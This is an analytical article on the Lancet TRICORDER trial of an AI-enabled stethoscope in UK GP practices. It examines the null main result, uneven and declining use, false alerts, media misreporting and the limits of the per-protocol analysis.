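# Uptake, false alerts and referral burden in the Lancet trial of an AI stethoscope in GP practices

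## The trial, the device and the care it was meant to change

UK general practices that received an AI-enabled stethoscope diagnosed no more heart failure over twelve months than practices without one. Diagnosis also did not shift from hospital admissions to community care, the other change the investigators hoped for.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reported the trial in The Lancet as *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. A team at Imperial College London led the trial, which covered 205 GP practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. The AI stethoscope was the Eko DUO, made by the Californian company Eko Health. It records heart sounds and the heart's electrical activity, and software checks the recordings for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valvular heart disease.

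### Three conditions that doctors often find late

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, or fills too stiffly, to meet the body's needs. Typical symptoms are breathlessness, fatigue and swollen legs or feet. Doctors classify the condition by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) that leaves with each beat. An ejection fraction of 40% or less counts as reduced. About half of patients with heart failure fall into that group, according to *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues, 2022). The AI stethoscope's heart failure algorithm targets only that group.

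Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. In valvular heart disease, one or more heart valves do not work properly, and the disturbed blood flow often makes a murmur, an extra sound that a doctor can hear through an ordinary stethoscope.

All three are treatable, but treatment for heart failure tends to start late. According to the trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), published in BMJ Open under the same main title as the Lancet paper, 70% to 80% of new heart failure diagnoses follow an emergency hospital admission. Most of those patients had already seen someone in primary care, where a clinician might have caught the disease sooner. Early diagnosis lets patients start inexpensive drugs that slow the disease and lengthen life. The same group had earlier estimated that diagnosing heart failure in the community rather than in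 hospital also saves the NHS £2,500 per patient.

Heart failure is hard for GPs to diagnose because its symptoms, such as breathlessness and tiredness, have many causes, and no quick test in the consulting room can confirm it or rule it out. A GP who suspects it orders a blood test for NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart. A high result leads to an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, often after a long wait. The investigators wanted to add a check to something GPs already do, listening to the chest.

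### One examination, step by step

The AI stethoscope has a diaphragm and tubing, and a clinician can use it as a normal stethoscope. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* (2025) described its chest piece as about the size of a playing card. The chest piece has a microphone and two electrodes.

An examination runs as follows.

1. The clinician opens the Eko app on a smartphone, which connects to the stethoscope by Bluetooth, and places the chest piece at the upper left edge of the patient's breastbone. Doctors call this the pulmonary position. Bachtiger and colleagues had compared it with three other places on the chest and a handheld position in 1,050 London patients. It gave a usable electrical trace in 93.3% of them, against 80.6% at the worst position, and the heart failure algorithm was most accurate there.

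2. The clinician holds the device still for 15 seconds. It records a single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity from one angle where a standard hospital ECG uses twelve leads, and a phonocardiogram, a recording of the heart sounds.

3. The app displays the waveforms. In the 2022 study a separate algorithm first judged whether the ECG was clean enough to interpret, and the app told the operator if it was not.

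4. The phone passes the recordings over Wi-Fi or a mobile network to algorithms in the cloud. Neither the phone nor the stethoscope stores them. This is why the trial excluded practices with poor connections in their consulting rooms.

5. Three algorithms return three yes-or-no answers: one for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, one for atrial fibrillation and one for valvular heart disease. A "yes" from any of them is an alert.

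At least for heart failure, the yes or no result is based on a probability. The algorithm that Bachtiger and colleagues tested is a convolutional neural network, a type of software that learns patterns from examples. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had developed it from 35,970 ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram from the same patient, so that the network could learn which electrical patterns go with a weak left ventricle. The algorithm used the first ten seconds of the ECG and ignored the heart sounds. It estimated the probability of a reduced ejection fraction and gave a yes if that probability passed a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more people with the condition but also raises more false alerts, meaning alerts for a condition that follow-up tests do not confirm.

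A negative result for heart failure does not rule it out, because a patient whose heart is too stiff to fill properly can have a normal ejection fraction. The valve disease algorithm detects murmurs, which are only a sign of valve disease. An alert is therefore a reason to test further. The device and its algorithms had UK regulatory approval for use in ordinary care, and the local NHS bodies had agreed a guideline on what clinicians should do after an alert.

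A patient may have more than one examination, so a count of examinations is not a count of patients.

### How the investigators set up the trial

TRICORDER was a cluster-randomised trial that randomly assigned whole practices, rather than individual patients, to one of two groups. Kelshiker and colleagues randomised by practice because the NHS organises its clinical, financial and data rules at that level. Between 30 October 2023 and 22 May 2024, they assigned 96 practices (701,933 registered patients) to the intervention group and 109 practices (851,242 patients) to the control group.

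Each intervention practice was due to receive three to six stethoscopes, according to MedPath's copy of the trial's public register entry, *Triple Cardiovascular Disease Detection With an Artificial Intelligence-enabled Stethoscope*. The research team gave one in-person training session, helped clinicians install the app on their own phones and left a summary of the guideline next to each device. After that, clinicians decided when to use it, with no quota and no rules in the protocol about which patients to examine. The protocol noted that having no required level of use might limit sustained use, and use did decline over the year. Clinicians in control practices carried on as before, relying on clinical judgement alone to decide whom to test.

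Masking was impossible because each practice knew whether it had the new stethoscope. Knowing they were part of a heart study could have made clinicians in both groups look harder for heart disease. Control practices had also signed up, and the investigators planned to send clinicians in every practice a questionnaire about their confidence in detecting it.

The investigators counted diagnoses from the codes that NHS staff enter in medical records, rather than following patients up themselves. They used a secure database that pools GP and hospital data with names removed. The first main endpoint was the rate of newly coded heart failure. The second was whether the diagnosis came from a hospital admission or the community. Secondary endpoints included new diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease, the accuracy of the algorithms and how much clinicians used the device. The protocol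 also listed the use of diagnostic tests.

Coded records make it possible to cover a million and a half people without asking GPs to fill in forms, but they seldom show which type of heart failure a patient has. The main endpoint therefore counted every type, although the algorithm is designed to detect only reduced ejection fraction. Kelshiker and colleagues gave two further reasons: taking part might make clinicians more alert to heart failure in general, and sorting the types by hand would have been slow and expensive. But if half of new diagnoses involve a reduced ejection fraction and the device raised those by 20%, the total would rise by only 10%, which is harder to detect.

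### Whether North Wales took part

The protocol describes a trial in urban North West London and rural North Wales, and presents this mix as a strength. The published evidence suggests that the trial ran only in London. The August 2023 version of the register entry, copied on Trials.co, placed the 200 planned practices in both regions. In MedPath's later copy, the detailed description mentions only North West London and the only listed location is there, though the brief summary still names both regions. BBC News, in a report excerpted by Patient Safety Learning, placed all 205 surgeries in west and north-west London. Digital Health gave much the same location in September 2025, and named Wales as a place where the device would go next.

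It is safest to read the result as applying to practices in and around North West London, since every report of the finished trial points to that area. However, none of these sources states outright that North Wales contributed no practices, and the Lancet abstract refers only to the UK. The trial did not test how the device would perform in rural practices, where patients travel further for a heart scan.

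### Who paid for it

The UK government's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the British Heart Foundation and Imperial Health Charity funded the work. O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* reported at the launch that the NIHR award was £1.2 million. Under the protocol, Eko Health has no part in designing, conducting, analysing, interpreting or reporting the trial.

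### The main result

The main analysis was by intention to treat. It compared all the practices randomly assigned to the device with all those assigned to usual care, whether or not the first group used it. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the offer of the device. If practices that lost interest were dropped, the remaining ones might differ from the controls in other ways, such as having keener doctors or sicker patients. Zurlo (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e auscultazione cardiaca in Medicina Generale*, explained to Italian GPs that intention-to-treat analysis tests whether introducing the technology brings an overall benefit, which is what a health service needs to know.

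The investigators compared the two groups using an incidence rate ratio (IRR), the rate of new diagnoses in the intervention group divided by the rate in the control group. They measured each rate per 1,000 patient-years, where one patient-year is one person registered for one year. An IRR of 1 means equal rates, and an IRR of 1.10 would mean a 10% higher rate in the practices with the device.

For heart failure, Kelshiker and colleagues found an incidence rate ratio of 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02. The best estimate is therefore a 6% lower rate of diagnosis with the device, and the data are compatible with anything from 14% lower to 2% higher. Because the interval includes 1, the result does not show that the device reduced diagnoses. The hoped-for benefit was an increase, and Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, pointed out in StatsChat's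 *Waiting for the details* (2026) that an interval with its upper end at 2% is evidence against a meaningful benefit, not just a lack of evidence for one.

The protocol supports his reading. Kelshiker and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.62 to 0.79 heart failure diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year. They called this a 22% increase, though it is actually 27%. With either percentage, the smallest effect they planned to detect lies far outside the interval they obtained.

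The raw counts give a lower ratio of new cases than the published 0.94. *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf's account of the trial for Imperial, reports 1,342 new cases in the intervention group and 1,984 in the control group. Divided by the number of registered patients, that is about 1.9 and 2.3 cases per 1,000, a ratio of roughly 0.82. Neither ratio favours the device, since both are below 1. The published figure presumably includes an adjustment for differences between practices, but neither Medcalf's article nor the Lancet abstract explains it. Age is an unlikely reason for the gap. Patients in the intervention group were on average a year older, at 44.5 against 43.5, according to Hinze in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. Heart failure becomes more common with age, so correcting for that difference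 should lower the ratio.

The abstract reports no significant difference in either community-based or hospital-based diagnoses, the second main endpoint, but does not give the numbers for each. Hinze also reported no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valvular heart disease when practices were compared as randomised.

Coverage by the BBC and the Guardian in August 2025 would have led readers to expect a different result. They reported on a conference presentation in which patients examined with the device were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. StatsChat noted that those figures came from a different analysis of the same trial, which compared examined patients with similar patients in control practices.

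## How much practices used the stethoscope

Over twelve months, 972 clinicians in the 96 practices that had the AI stethoscope recorded 12,725 examinations with it, according to the Lancet abstract by Kelshiker and colleagues. In September 2025, the manufacturer, Eko Health, reported over 12,800 examinations by nearly 1,000 clinicians. The examination counts differ by about 1%, too little to matter for any averages calculated from them.

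### The averages

| Measure | Calculation | Examinations |
|--|--|--|
| Per practice over 12 months | 12,725 ÷ 96 | about 133 |
| Per practice per month | 133 ÷ 12 | about 11 |
| Per clinical user over 12 months | 12,725 ÷ 972 | about 13 |
| Per 100 registered patients over 12 months | 12,725 ÷ 701,933 × 100 | about 1.8 |

Eleven examinations a month is about one every two working days for a whole practice. Practices had about ten users each, so the average user recorded roughly one examination a month. Even if practices had only the planned minimum of three stethoscopes each, or 288 in all, each stethoscope recorded less than one examination a week on average.

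The number of users would be more informative alongside the number of clinicians who could have used the device. Under the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues were to log every clinician who declined to install the app, but neither the abstract nor Imperial's public statements include the number who declined.

Any patient examined twice counts twice in the total, so clinicians examined at most 1.8% of registered patients with the device in a year. Many people on a practice's list have no reason to have their heart checked in a given year, so a better measure of uptake would be the share of all chest examinations in which clinicians chose the AI stethoscope over an ordinary one. The abstract and Imperial's statements do not give that share.

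### Use against the protocol's expectations

Before the trial, Kelshiker and colleagues estimated that at least 60 eligible patients per practice would receive a stethoscope examination in routine care each year. Actual use was 133 examinations per practice, more than double that number.

Sixty patients a year is a low minimum for a GP practice, at slightly more than one a week. The practices that received the device had about 7,300 patients each, so 60 examinations would have reached fewer than 1% of them. The investigators used 60 as a minimum when they calculated how large the trial had to be, and the protocol does not explain how they chose it. The comparison with actual use is also inexact, because the estimate was a number of patients, whereas the trial reported a number of examinations.

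The protocol set a level at which low use would call for action: an average of less than five recordings per practice a month. Five a month is 60 a year, so the threshold matches the planning estimate. The investigators were to check it at an interim review, six months after the first practice joined. If use was too low, the trial's steering committee had several options:

- interviews with heavy and light users
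- repeat training
- newer hardware and software
- a connection between the stethoscope and the electronic health record
- moving stethoscopes to newly enrolled practices

Imperial did not report the review's findings in its statements. The average was probably above the threshold, because it was 11 a month over the whole year and was probably higher in the early months, since use fell as the year went on. But the first practice joined on 30 October 2023 and the last on 22 May, so the review, at about the end of April 2024, took place while practices were still joining. If the investigators included practices that had only just received their stethoscopes, the average at the review would have been lower.

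### Five practices made a third of the recordings

Use was very uneven across practices. According to Pillay's newsletter essay about the trial, *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, the five busiest practices made 34% of all recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth.

Thirty-four percent of the 12,725 examinations is about 4,327, which leaves about 8,398 for the other 91 practices, an average of about 92 each. The first two rows of the table are approximate because they use 2,500 for "nearly a fifth".

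| Practices | Examinations in the year | Per practice | Per practice per month |
|--|--|--|--|
| The busiest practice | about 2,500 | about 2,500 | about 208 |
| The next four | about 1,800 | about 450 | about 38 |
| The other 91 | about 8,400 | about 92 | about 8 |

On these figures, one practice did about ten examinations with the AI stethoscope every working day, while the other 91 averaged about two a week each. If the five busiest practices had the usual ten users each, users at the other practices averaged about nine examinations each over the year.

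Practice size cannot plausibly explain the gap. Pillay does not give the size of the busiest practice, but to record 2,500 examinations at the overall rate of 1.8 per 100 patients, it would have needed about 138,000 patients, some sixteen times as many as the average UK practice.

Without the five busiest practices, the average drops from 133 to 92, which is still above the protocol's 60. But 92 is also an average, and it includes practices that stopped using the stethoscope during the year. The median would better show typical use, but neither the abstract nor Pillay gives it.

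The protocol's threshold, an average of five recordings a month per practice, also has a weakness when use is this uneven. Across 96 practices, it requires 480 recordings a month in total. The five busiest practices together averaged about 360 a month over the year. If they kept that up, the other 91 could have averaged only 1.3 a month each and the threshold would still have been met.

The evidence that use was concentrated comes only from Pillay, a second-hand source. Neither the Lancet abstract nor Medcalf's article for Imperial mentions it. Pillay presumably took his figures from the full Lancet paper, since use rates were among the trial's secondary endpoints and most of his other numbers match the abstract. However, he describes the 972 as staff trained to use the device, whereas the abstract calls them users. If some were trained but never examined anyone, the rest averaged more than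 13 examinations each. Pillay also refers to recordings rather than examinations. If clinicians sometimes recorded the same patient again after a poor signal, the split would be slightly different.

The investigators presented a more detailed analysis at the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 29 August 2025. The talk, given by a speaker from Imperial College London, was entitled *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope in primary care* (2025), and its subtitle included "utilisation and incentive characterisation". The congress's public page for the talk lists the title and date but no results, so it cannot be used to check Pillay's figures.

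### How far use fell

The Lancet abstract, as StatsChat quotes it, says that use "declined over time" and that clinicians blamed workflow barriers. It does not give the size of the decline. Two figures for the decline have been reported elsewhere, and they appear to conflict.

Pillay reported that nearly 40% of practices (about 38 of the 96) were no longer using the device by month 12. Digital Health reported in September 2025 that, after 12 months, 70% of practices (about 67) had stopped using it or used it infrequently.

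The two figures can both be true, because the larger one includes practices that still used the device infrequently. If 38 practices had stopped and 67 had either stopped or used it infrequently, about 29 were infrequent users. The remaining 29 or so still used it regularly. Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia told Hinze that many practices used the device infrequently or stopped over time.

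The 70% figure is hard to interpret because the coverage does not define "infrequently", which could mean two examinations a month or two a year. "After 12 months" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the end of the first year or some later date. Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, dated the figure to a year after practices received the stethoscopes, which fits Pillay's month 12. A later date would not conflict with Pillay's figure either, since more practices could have stopped using the stethoscopes by then.

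The 70% figure was circulating about five months before the Lancet paper appeared. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) repeats it in almost the same words as the outlet's earlier article, so the repetition is weak evidence that the paper itself contains the figure.

Some outlets misreported the 70% figure by shortening its description. National Health Executive wrote that 70% of surgeries "stopped using the device", which contradicts Pillay's figure. Fox News applied the 70% to practitioners instead of practices. A practice with ten users is still using the device if one of them is, so the share of clinicians who stopped could be much higher than the share of practices. None of this coverage gives a separate count of clinicians who stopped.

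In both Medcalf's article and NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, Kelshiker, one of the investigators, said that use fell in "some practices" because the device added steps and did not fit well with electronic health records. But if Pillay is right, more than a third of practices had stopped using it altogether.

The decline also means that the average of 11 examinations a month overstates use at the end of the trial. Neither the abstract nor Imperial's statements include monthly totals, which would show whether use fell within weeks or gradually over the year.

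### Examinations mistaken for patients with symptoms

Much of the coverage misdescribes the 12,725 patients. Digital Health got almost every part of the description wrong when it wrote in 2026 that the trial tested the stethoscope with "12,725 patients who showed symptoms of heart failure" across 205 GP surgeries. It had written nearly the same in 2025.

The number is a count of examinations. The abstract does not give the number of different patients, which may be difficult to establish. According to StatsChat, the investigators lacked the information to link everyone they examined to medical records, and could analyse only about half.

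All 12,725 examinations took place in the 96 practices that had the device, an average of about 133 per practice. Dividing the total by all 205 practices gives 62, less than half the true average. The BBC report excerpted by Patient Safety Learning correctly referred to 96 surgeries, but it too counted patients instead of examinations, giving a figure of more than 12,000 patients.

Kelshiker and colleagues let clinicians follow the local guideline or use the device whenever they thought a stethoscope examination was appropriate, so patients did not need to have symptoms. Many may well have been breathless or tired, but the abstract does not give a number. The mistaken idea that symptoms were required may come from the researchers' advice for future use, which Digital Health also reported, that doctors should use the device only for patients with suspected heart problems.

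Galvin made a larger version of the same mistake, writing that the study included more than 1.5 million patients with symptoms such as fatigue or shortness of breath. That is the total number of patients registered at the 205 practices, whether or not they had symptoms or saw a doctor during the year.

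## Why use fell, and what happened after the trial

Clinicians used the AI stethoscope less as the year went on because it added work to their consultations, according to the investigators. The main complaint was that it did not connect to the electronic health record, the software GPs use to write up each visit. No figures on use after the trial appear to be public.

### The work around a 15-second recording

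Even a clinician who liked the device noticed the extra work. Yasmin Razak, the senior GP at the Golborne Medical Centre in west London, one of the practices that received it, had been using it for a few weeks in November 2023 when she praised its speed and ease of use in a report carried by Today in the Markets. But she also said that she and her colleagues would have to get used to pairing it with a phone and charging it regularly.

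The table follows a clinician through one consultation with the AI stethoscope.

| Added step | Evidence from the trial that it was a barrier |
|--|--|
| Keeping the stethoscope charged | Razak named it as an extra step |
| Pairing it with a phone | Razak named it as an extra step |
| Opening the app on a personal phone | None specific to this step |
| Getting a clean signal | Sometimes frustrating, according to Pillay |
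| Reading the result | None |
| Typing the result into the patient's record | Clinicians had to do this by hand, according to Pillay |

Under the protocol, the research team was to pair every clinician's phone with every stethoscope in the practice during its training visit, so pairing should have been needed only once. Clinicians who joined later or bought a new phone would presumably have had to pair their phones themselves.

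Opening an app can go wrong during an appointment. In Health Innovation North East North Cumbria's *An Evaluation of an Eko Digital Stethoscope* (2023), a paramedic who tested a related Eko model complained that the app disconnected itself and asked for a new sign-in while the patient waited. The published accounts of TRICORDER do not mention this fault.

A poor signal means recording again. Reading the yes-or-no results is the easy part.

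Then the clinician had to copy the result into the patient's record. Kelshiker and colleagues planned to send results automatically, but only to the research database, where the investigators would match them to patient records with the names removed.

It is unclear how long the extra steps took. Pillay wrote of a 15-second interaction that adds two minutes of friction, but he seems to have meant this as an illustration, since he cites no timings. Two extra minutes would take up a fifth of a ten-minute GP appointment.

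### Training and support

Each practice was to have one training session, at which trainers would put a stethoscope in every consulting room, demonstrate an examination and show clinicians what to do about a poor signal. They would leave the guideline summary beside each device, with a sheet on how to examine a patient and fix problems. The protocol does not mention a second session for clinicians who missed the first or joined the practice later.

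After that, the main planned contact was a report by email every six months, three in all, to one nominated clinician in each practice. The reports were to give monthly figures for:

- the number of patients with an alert
- the share of those patients whom the practice referred to a specialist
- the share who received the recommended drugs

The list does not include the number of examinations. A practice that stopped using its stethoscopes in the second month would have waited four months for a report, which would have shown the drop only as a lack of alerts. The practice's other users, about nine on average, would have depended on the nominated clinician to tell them about it.

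Clinicians may also have received mixed messages about whom to examine. The protocol left that to their judgement, but when Kelshiker visited Golborne in November 2023, he asked staff to "use this on every and any adult that comes into the practice", according to Today in the Markets. He wanted to close the gap between the number of people with heart disease and the number with a diagnosis. Examining every adult could mean thousands of examinations a year for an average practice, against the 133 it recorded, and would take much more of a GP's time than examining the occasional breathless patient. However, this is a report of one visit, and the investigators may have given other practices different advice.

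NIHR Imperial BRC, the research centre that supported the trial, wrote that the device will make a significant difference only when doctors use it often and are trained to use it correctly. It did not say whether the single training session had been enough. Kelshiker did not mention training when explaining the decline in the same article.

### The remedies held in reserve

The protocol included remedies for low use, such as repeat training or a link to the health record, but neither Medcalf nor Pillay mentions the trial's steering committee using any of them.

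The committee may never have had a formal reason to act, since average use was probably above the protocol's threshold. Failure to finish setting up the device in every intervention practice would also have been a reason to act, but neither writer says whether that happened.

Of the remedies, the link to the health record best matches what clinicians complained about. It is also the only one for which there is some evidence of whether it was carried out, and that evidence suggests it was not. Kelshiker still gave poor integration as a reason for the decline when the Lancet paper came out, and Pillay wrote that there was no integration at all. Linking the two systems would have needed work by Eko and the suppliers of GP record software, which is hard to arrange in the middle of a one-year trial.

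The other remedies would not have solved that problem. Repeat training could have helped clinicians who struggled to get a clean signal, and newer hardware might have made charging or pairing easier. Moving stethoscopes to newly enrolled practices could have raised the total number of examinations, but would not have increased use in practices that had lost interest.

The protocol also allowed for interviews with heavy and light users. In September 2024, about four months after the review was due, a speaker from Imperial gave a talk called *Seeing and believing* (2024) at the European Society of Cardiology's congress. Its subtitle referred to "behavioural insights" from introducing the stethoscope in primary care, so the team was studying clinicians' behaviour by then. The congress's public page does not include the findings or show whether they came from interviews.

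### What clinicians said in the survey

Kelshiker and colleagues' secondary endpoints included what clinicians said helped or hindered their use of the stethoscope, but the Lancet abstract mentions only the broad complaint about workflow.

According to Pillay, the most common complaint was that the technology did not fit the way clinicians already worked. When the investigators asked what would most improve uptake, clinicians ranked integration with the electronic health record above financial incentives.

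The abstract, Imperial's statements and Pillay's essay don't give the survey's sample size or response rate, and no other source for them was found. Both matter because 972 clinicians used the device, and those who gave up after a week may have been the least likely to fill in a questionnaire. If so, the survey mostly reflects the views of people who kept using it and could miss why others stopped.

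Payment could still affect how much clinicians use the stethoscope, even though integration ranked first. It could be a close second, and doctors may be reluctant to tell researchers that money would change how they examine patients. Pillay concluded that clinicians did not want more pay for using the stethoscope and simply wanted it to stop getting in their way, but he later lists the lack of suitable financial incentives among the barriers that the investigators identified.

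The protocol included a second questionnaire for clinicians who had the device, the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten questions about how easy a product is to use, scored out of 100. A score would allow comparison with other medical software, but the same public accounts do not report one. Kelshiker and colleagues also planned to check which questionnaire answers were associated with heavy use of the stethoscope, which would test the reasons for low use better than asking clinicians to name them. The public accounts do not report those results either.

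Extra steps are a convincing explanation for low use overall. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports interviews with 29 clinicians from the American EAGLE trial, who also stressed smooth integration. In that trial, an AI alert appeared inside the ECG report.

These reasons explain the differences between practices less convincingly. Every practice had the same device and, if Pillay is right, had to enter the results by hand. Yet one practice recorded about 2,500 examinations, and more than a third stopped using the stethoscope altogether. Something else must have varied, perhaps whether a practice had an enthusiastic GP, a nurse with time to do the examinations or a routine that included the stethoscope. The protocol included plans to compare practices by clinicians' average age, team size and how each practice was staffed, which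 might show what the practices that used the stethoscope most had in common.

The extra steps were there from the first day, so they don't by themselves explain why use fell. Clinicians most likely put up with them only while the device was new. Razak described "excitement" about the stethoscope in the first weeks, and said that practices normally too busy to try new technology were signing up. That enthusiasm would be hard to sustain in a busy practice.

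### Whether false alerts drove clinicians away

Some commentators have suggested that use may also have fallen because repeated false alerts led GPs to stop trusting the stethoscope. Euronews (2025) reported that about two-thirds of the patients it flagged for possible heart failure did not have the condition.

Moth, a pseudonymous writer on a website for programmers, made this claim most directly in *An AI Stethoscope Found 3.5 Times More Heart Disease*, blaming "false-positive-driven abandonment" for the trial's negative main result. The article offers no evidence that any clinician stopped using the device for that reason. It also reports that the GPs surveyed named record integration as the change most likely to make them use it, which points to a different cause.

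Other coverage mentioned the false alerts and the fall in use close together without claiming that one caused the other. After describing the false alerts, Euronews said it was unclear whether doctors found the tool useful, then reported that 70% of practices had stopped using it regularly. Landymore's *Scientists Boast That Their AI-Powered Stethoscope Only Fails Two-Thirds of the Time* called the device "horrendously inaccurate", which criticises its results but is not evidence of why GPs stopped using it. Bad publicity cannot explain the decline during the trial, because the false alerts made the news after the congress in August 2025, and by then even the last practices to join had finished their twelve months.

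Most clinicians had little experience of their own by which to judge the alerts, though it could still have made them lose faith. The average user recorded about 13 examinations in the year. Even if one in five had produced a heart failure alert, that user would have seen only two or three. Finding out whether an alert was right also took time. The blood test usually took a couple of weeks locally, according to Today in the Markets, and UK patients waited eight to twelve months on average to see a cardiologist. Clinicians who stopped using the stethoscope in the first few months would seldom have known whether most of their alerts were right.

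Clinicians in the busiest practices would have seen far more false alerts than anyone else. If false alerts were the main reason clinicians stopped using the stethoscope, those practices should have been among the first to stop, but they recorded a third of all examinations.

In their statements, the investigators do not mention false alerts as a reason for the decline. This omission is weaker evidence against that explanation than it might be, because they also describe the algorithms as accurate, and a loss of trust would be hard to reconcile with that description. The published descriptions of the survey do not mention any question about false alerts or trust in the results. The System Usability Scale would not show whether false alerts contributed, since it measures how easy a product is to use and has no question about whether its results are right.

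False alerts may also have been part of what clinicians meant by workflow barriers. Whether or not an alert is correct, the GP has to explain it to the patient and usually order a blood test. A clinician who found this tiresome might have complained about workload without mentioning accuracy. Still, the available evidence suggests that use fell mainly because of extra steps and poor record integration.

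### Wales, south London and Sussex

In September 2025, Digital Health reported plans to introduce the AI stethoscope in GP practices in Wales, south London and Sussex. It added that a wider rollout would require efforts to fit the technology into GPs' routines.

The next report was a press release from the manufacturer, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), dated 29 January. In it, the company announced "expanded use" of its AI-enabled devices in practices across all three areas, but did not specify the model or give the number of practices, stethoscopes or examinations. Some practices may therefore have received a newer device than the Eko DUO. As of early December 2026, this appears to be the latest public news of the rollouts.

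The release suggests that at least some practices in each area have the devices. It is weak evidence of anything more, because Eko sells them and because clinicians in the trial did not always use the stethoscopes they were given. Neither Digital Health nor Eko mentioned a new link to GP record systems. If practices in the new areas also have to type in results by hand, there is little reason to expect use to fall less there than it did in the trial.

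The original plan for the trial included North Wales, where more than 50 practices could have taken part, so the rollout in Wales may be a later version of that plan rather than a sign of new demand. Neither source says which part of Wales is involved.

The advice on whom to examine did change. The researchers later recommended examining only patients with suspected heart problems, which was very different from Kelshiker's request at Golborne. Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia told Hinze that AI stethoscopes must not add to clinicians' workload, and suggested connecting them to medical records and using them for higher-risk patients. Limiting use in this way would give each practice fewer examinations to fit in. It would also make the number of examinations a poor measure of success in the new areas, since a practice that followed the advice might record fewer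 than one that examined everybody. A better measure would be the share of patients with suspected heart problems whom clinicians examined with the device.

No figures were found for continued use in the original 96 practices either. They may exist, because practices were to be enrolled for 18 months under the protocol and the published results cover 12. Cost could also affect whether practices carry on. The stethoscopes were free to practices during the trial, but Moth prices the device at $379 and the AI software at $120 a year, without giving a source. It is unclear who, if anyone, has paid for the software in those practices since the trial ended.

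### A related Eko stethoscope in north-east England

Most participants in the evaluation from north-east England said they would keep using an Eko stethoscope, but they had neither ECG nor AI, which limits the comparison with the trial. Health Innovation North East North Cumbria, a regional body that helps the NHS try out new technology, ran the evaluation in 2023. It tested the Eko CORE, which amplifies and records sounds but does not take an ECG. One tester asked Eko for help getting the AI to work, and the company replied that the AI was not available in the UK.

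The evaluators gave out 17 devices for 10 to 12 weeks and then interviewed 14 people who had tried them. More than three-quarters intended to keep using the device. One GP had put his old stethoscope away and was using the new one four or five times a day, while another participant had not used it in the surgery at all.

These answers are not comparable with the usage data from TRICORDER. The evaluators asked people what they did and intended to do, but did not log their use. Nine of the 14 had volunteered because they were interested in new technology, and the test was too short to show a decline over a year. The GP's four or five uses a day were also ordinary listening, whereas TRICORDER counted only examinations recorded with the AI. A clinician who used the Eko DUO as a normal stethoscope all day, without opening the app, would have added nothing to the total.

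The interviews support some of the explanations for the decline in the London practices. Half the participants had no practical problems, but two had run out of battery, one of them in the middle of a consultation. Two GPs wanted more help using the device, and one of them had found the app tricky to set up. Another GP thought a stethoscope like this had to become part of normal practice, because people who used it only now and then would forget about it.

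## What low use does and does not explain about the result

The investigators think the AI stethoscope worked, but that clinicians used it too little to raise the number of diagnoses across whole practices. Medcalf, in the article for Imperial, attributed the unchanged total mainly to doctors' inconsistent use of the device. Pillay called the gap between the device's potential and its results "almost entirely an implementation problem".

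Low use could easily have kept the total from rising much. But that does not show that the device helped the patients clinicians examined with it, and the evidence on those patients is weaker than the size of the trial suggests.

### The results for examined patients

The investigators based their view on a second analysis, which they called per-protocol. It compared patients who had at least one examination with similar patients in control practices. StatsChat quotes the results from the Lancet abstract.

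| New diagnoses | Incidence rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|--|--|--|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valvular heart disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

All three intervals lie above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The examined patients were also diagnosed sooner, as Dannii Dougherty told Hinze.

However, the intervals are wide. For heart failure, the data are compatible with a rate from 28% higher to more than four times as high. The public accounts do not give the number of diagnoses in each group, but we can estimate it roughly from the width of the interval. For two groups of equal size, the variance of the logarithm of the rate ratio is about 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of diagnoses. An interval of 1.28 to 4.26 therefore implies about 35 heart failure diagnoses among the examined patients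 and 15 among their matches. If the investigators widened the interval to allow for differences between practices, the real numbers would be higher.

A few practices may also have strongly influenced these results. If Pillay is right that five practices made a third of all recordings, the comparison partly reflects how those five choose patients, order tests and enter diagnoses.

### Why this comparison is not randomised

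Practices were randomly assigned to receive the AI stethoscope, but clinicians chose which patients to examine with it. A GP is more likely to listen to the heart of a patient who is breathless than one with a sore knee, and the breathless patient is more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the GP uses.

The investigators tried to correct for this through their choice of control patients. According to StatsChat, each control patient had at least one face-to-face consultation, though the clinician did not necessarily use a stethoscope. Pillay adds that the investigators used propensity matching, which estimates from patients' recorded characteristics how likely they were to be examined, then pairs examined patients with control patients who have similar estimates.

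Thomas Lumley objected in his StatsChat post that the result now depends on how similar the investigators could make the two groups. He accepted that the difference might be a real benefit of the device, but said there was no longer really randomised evidence on the question.

Matching only partly addresses this problem. It can balance anything in the medical record, such as age, sex and earlier diagnoses, but not signs the GP noticed during the appointment and never coded, such as swollen ankles or breathlessness after walking down the corridor. Those signs would also prompt a GP to use the AI stethoscope. The faster diagnosis could have the same cause, because a GP who already suspects heart disease orders tests sooner.

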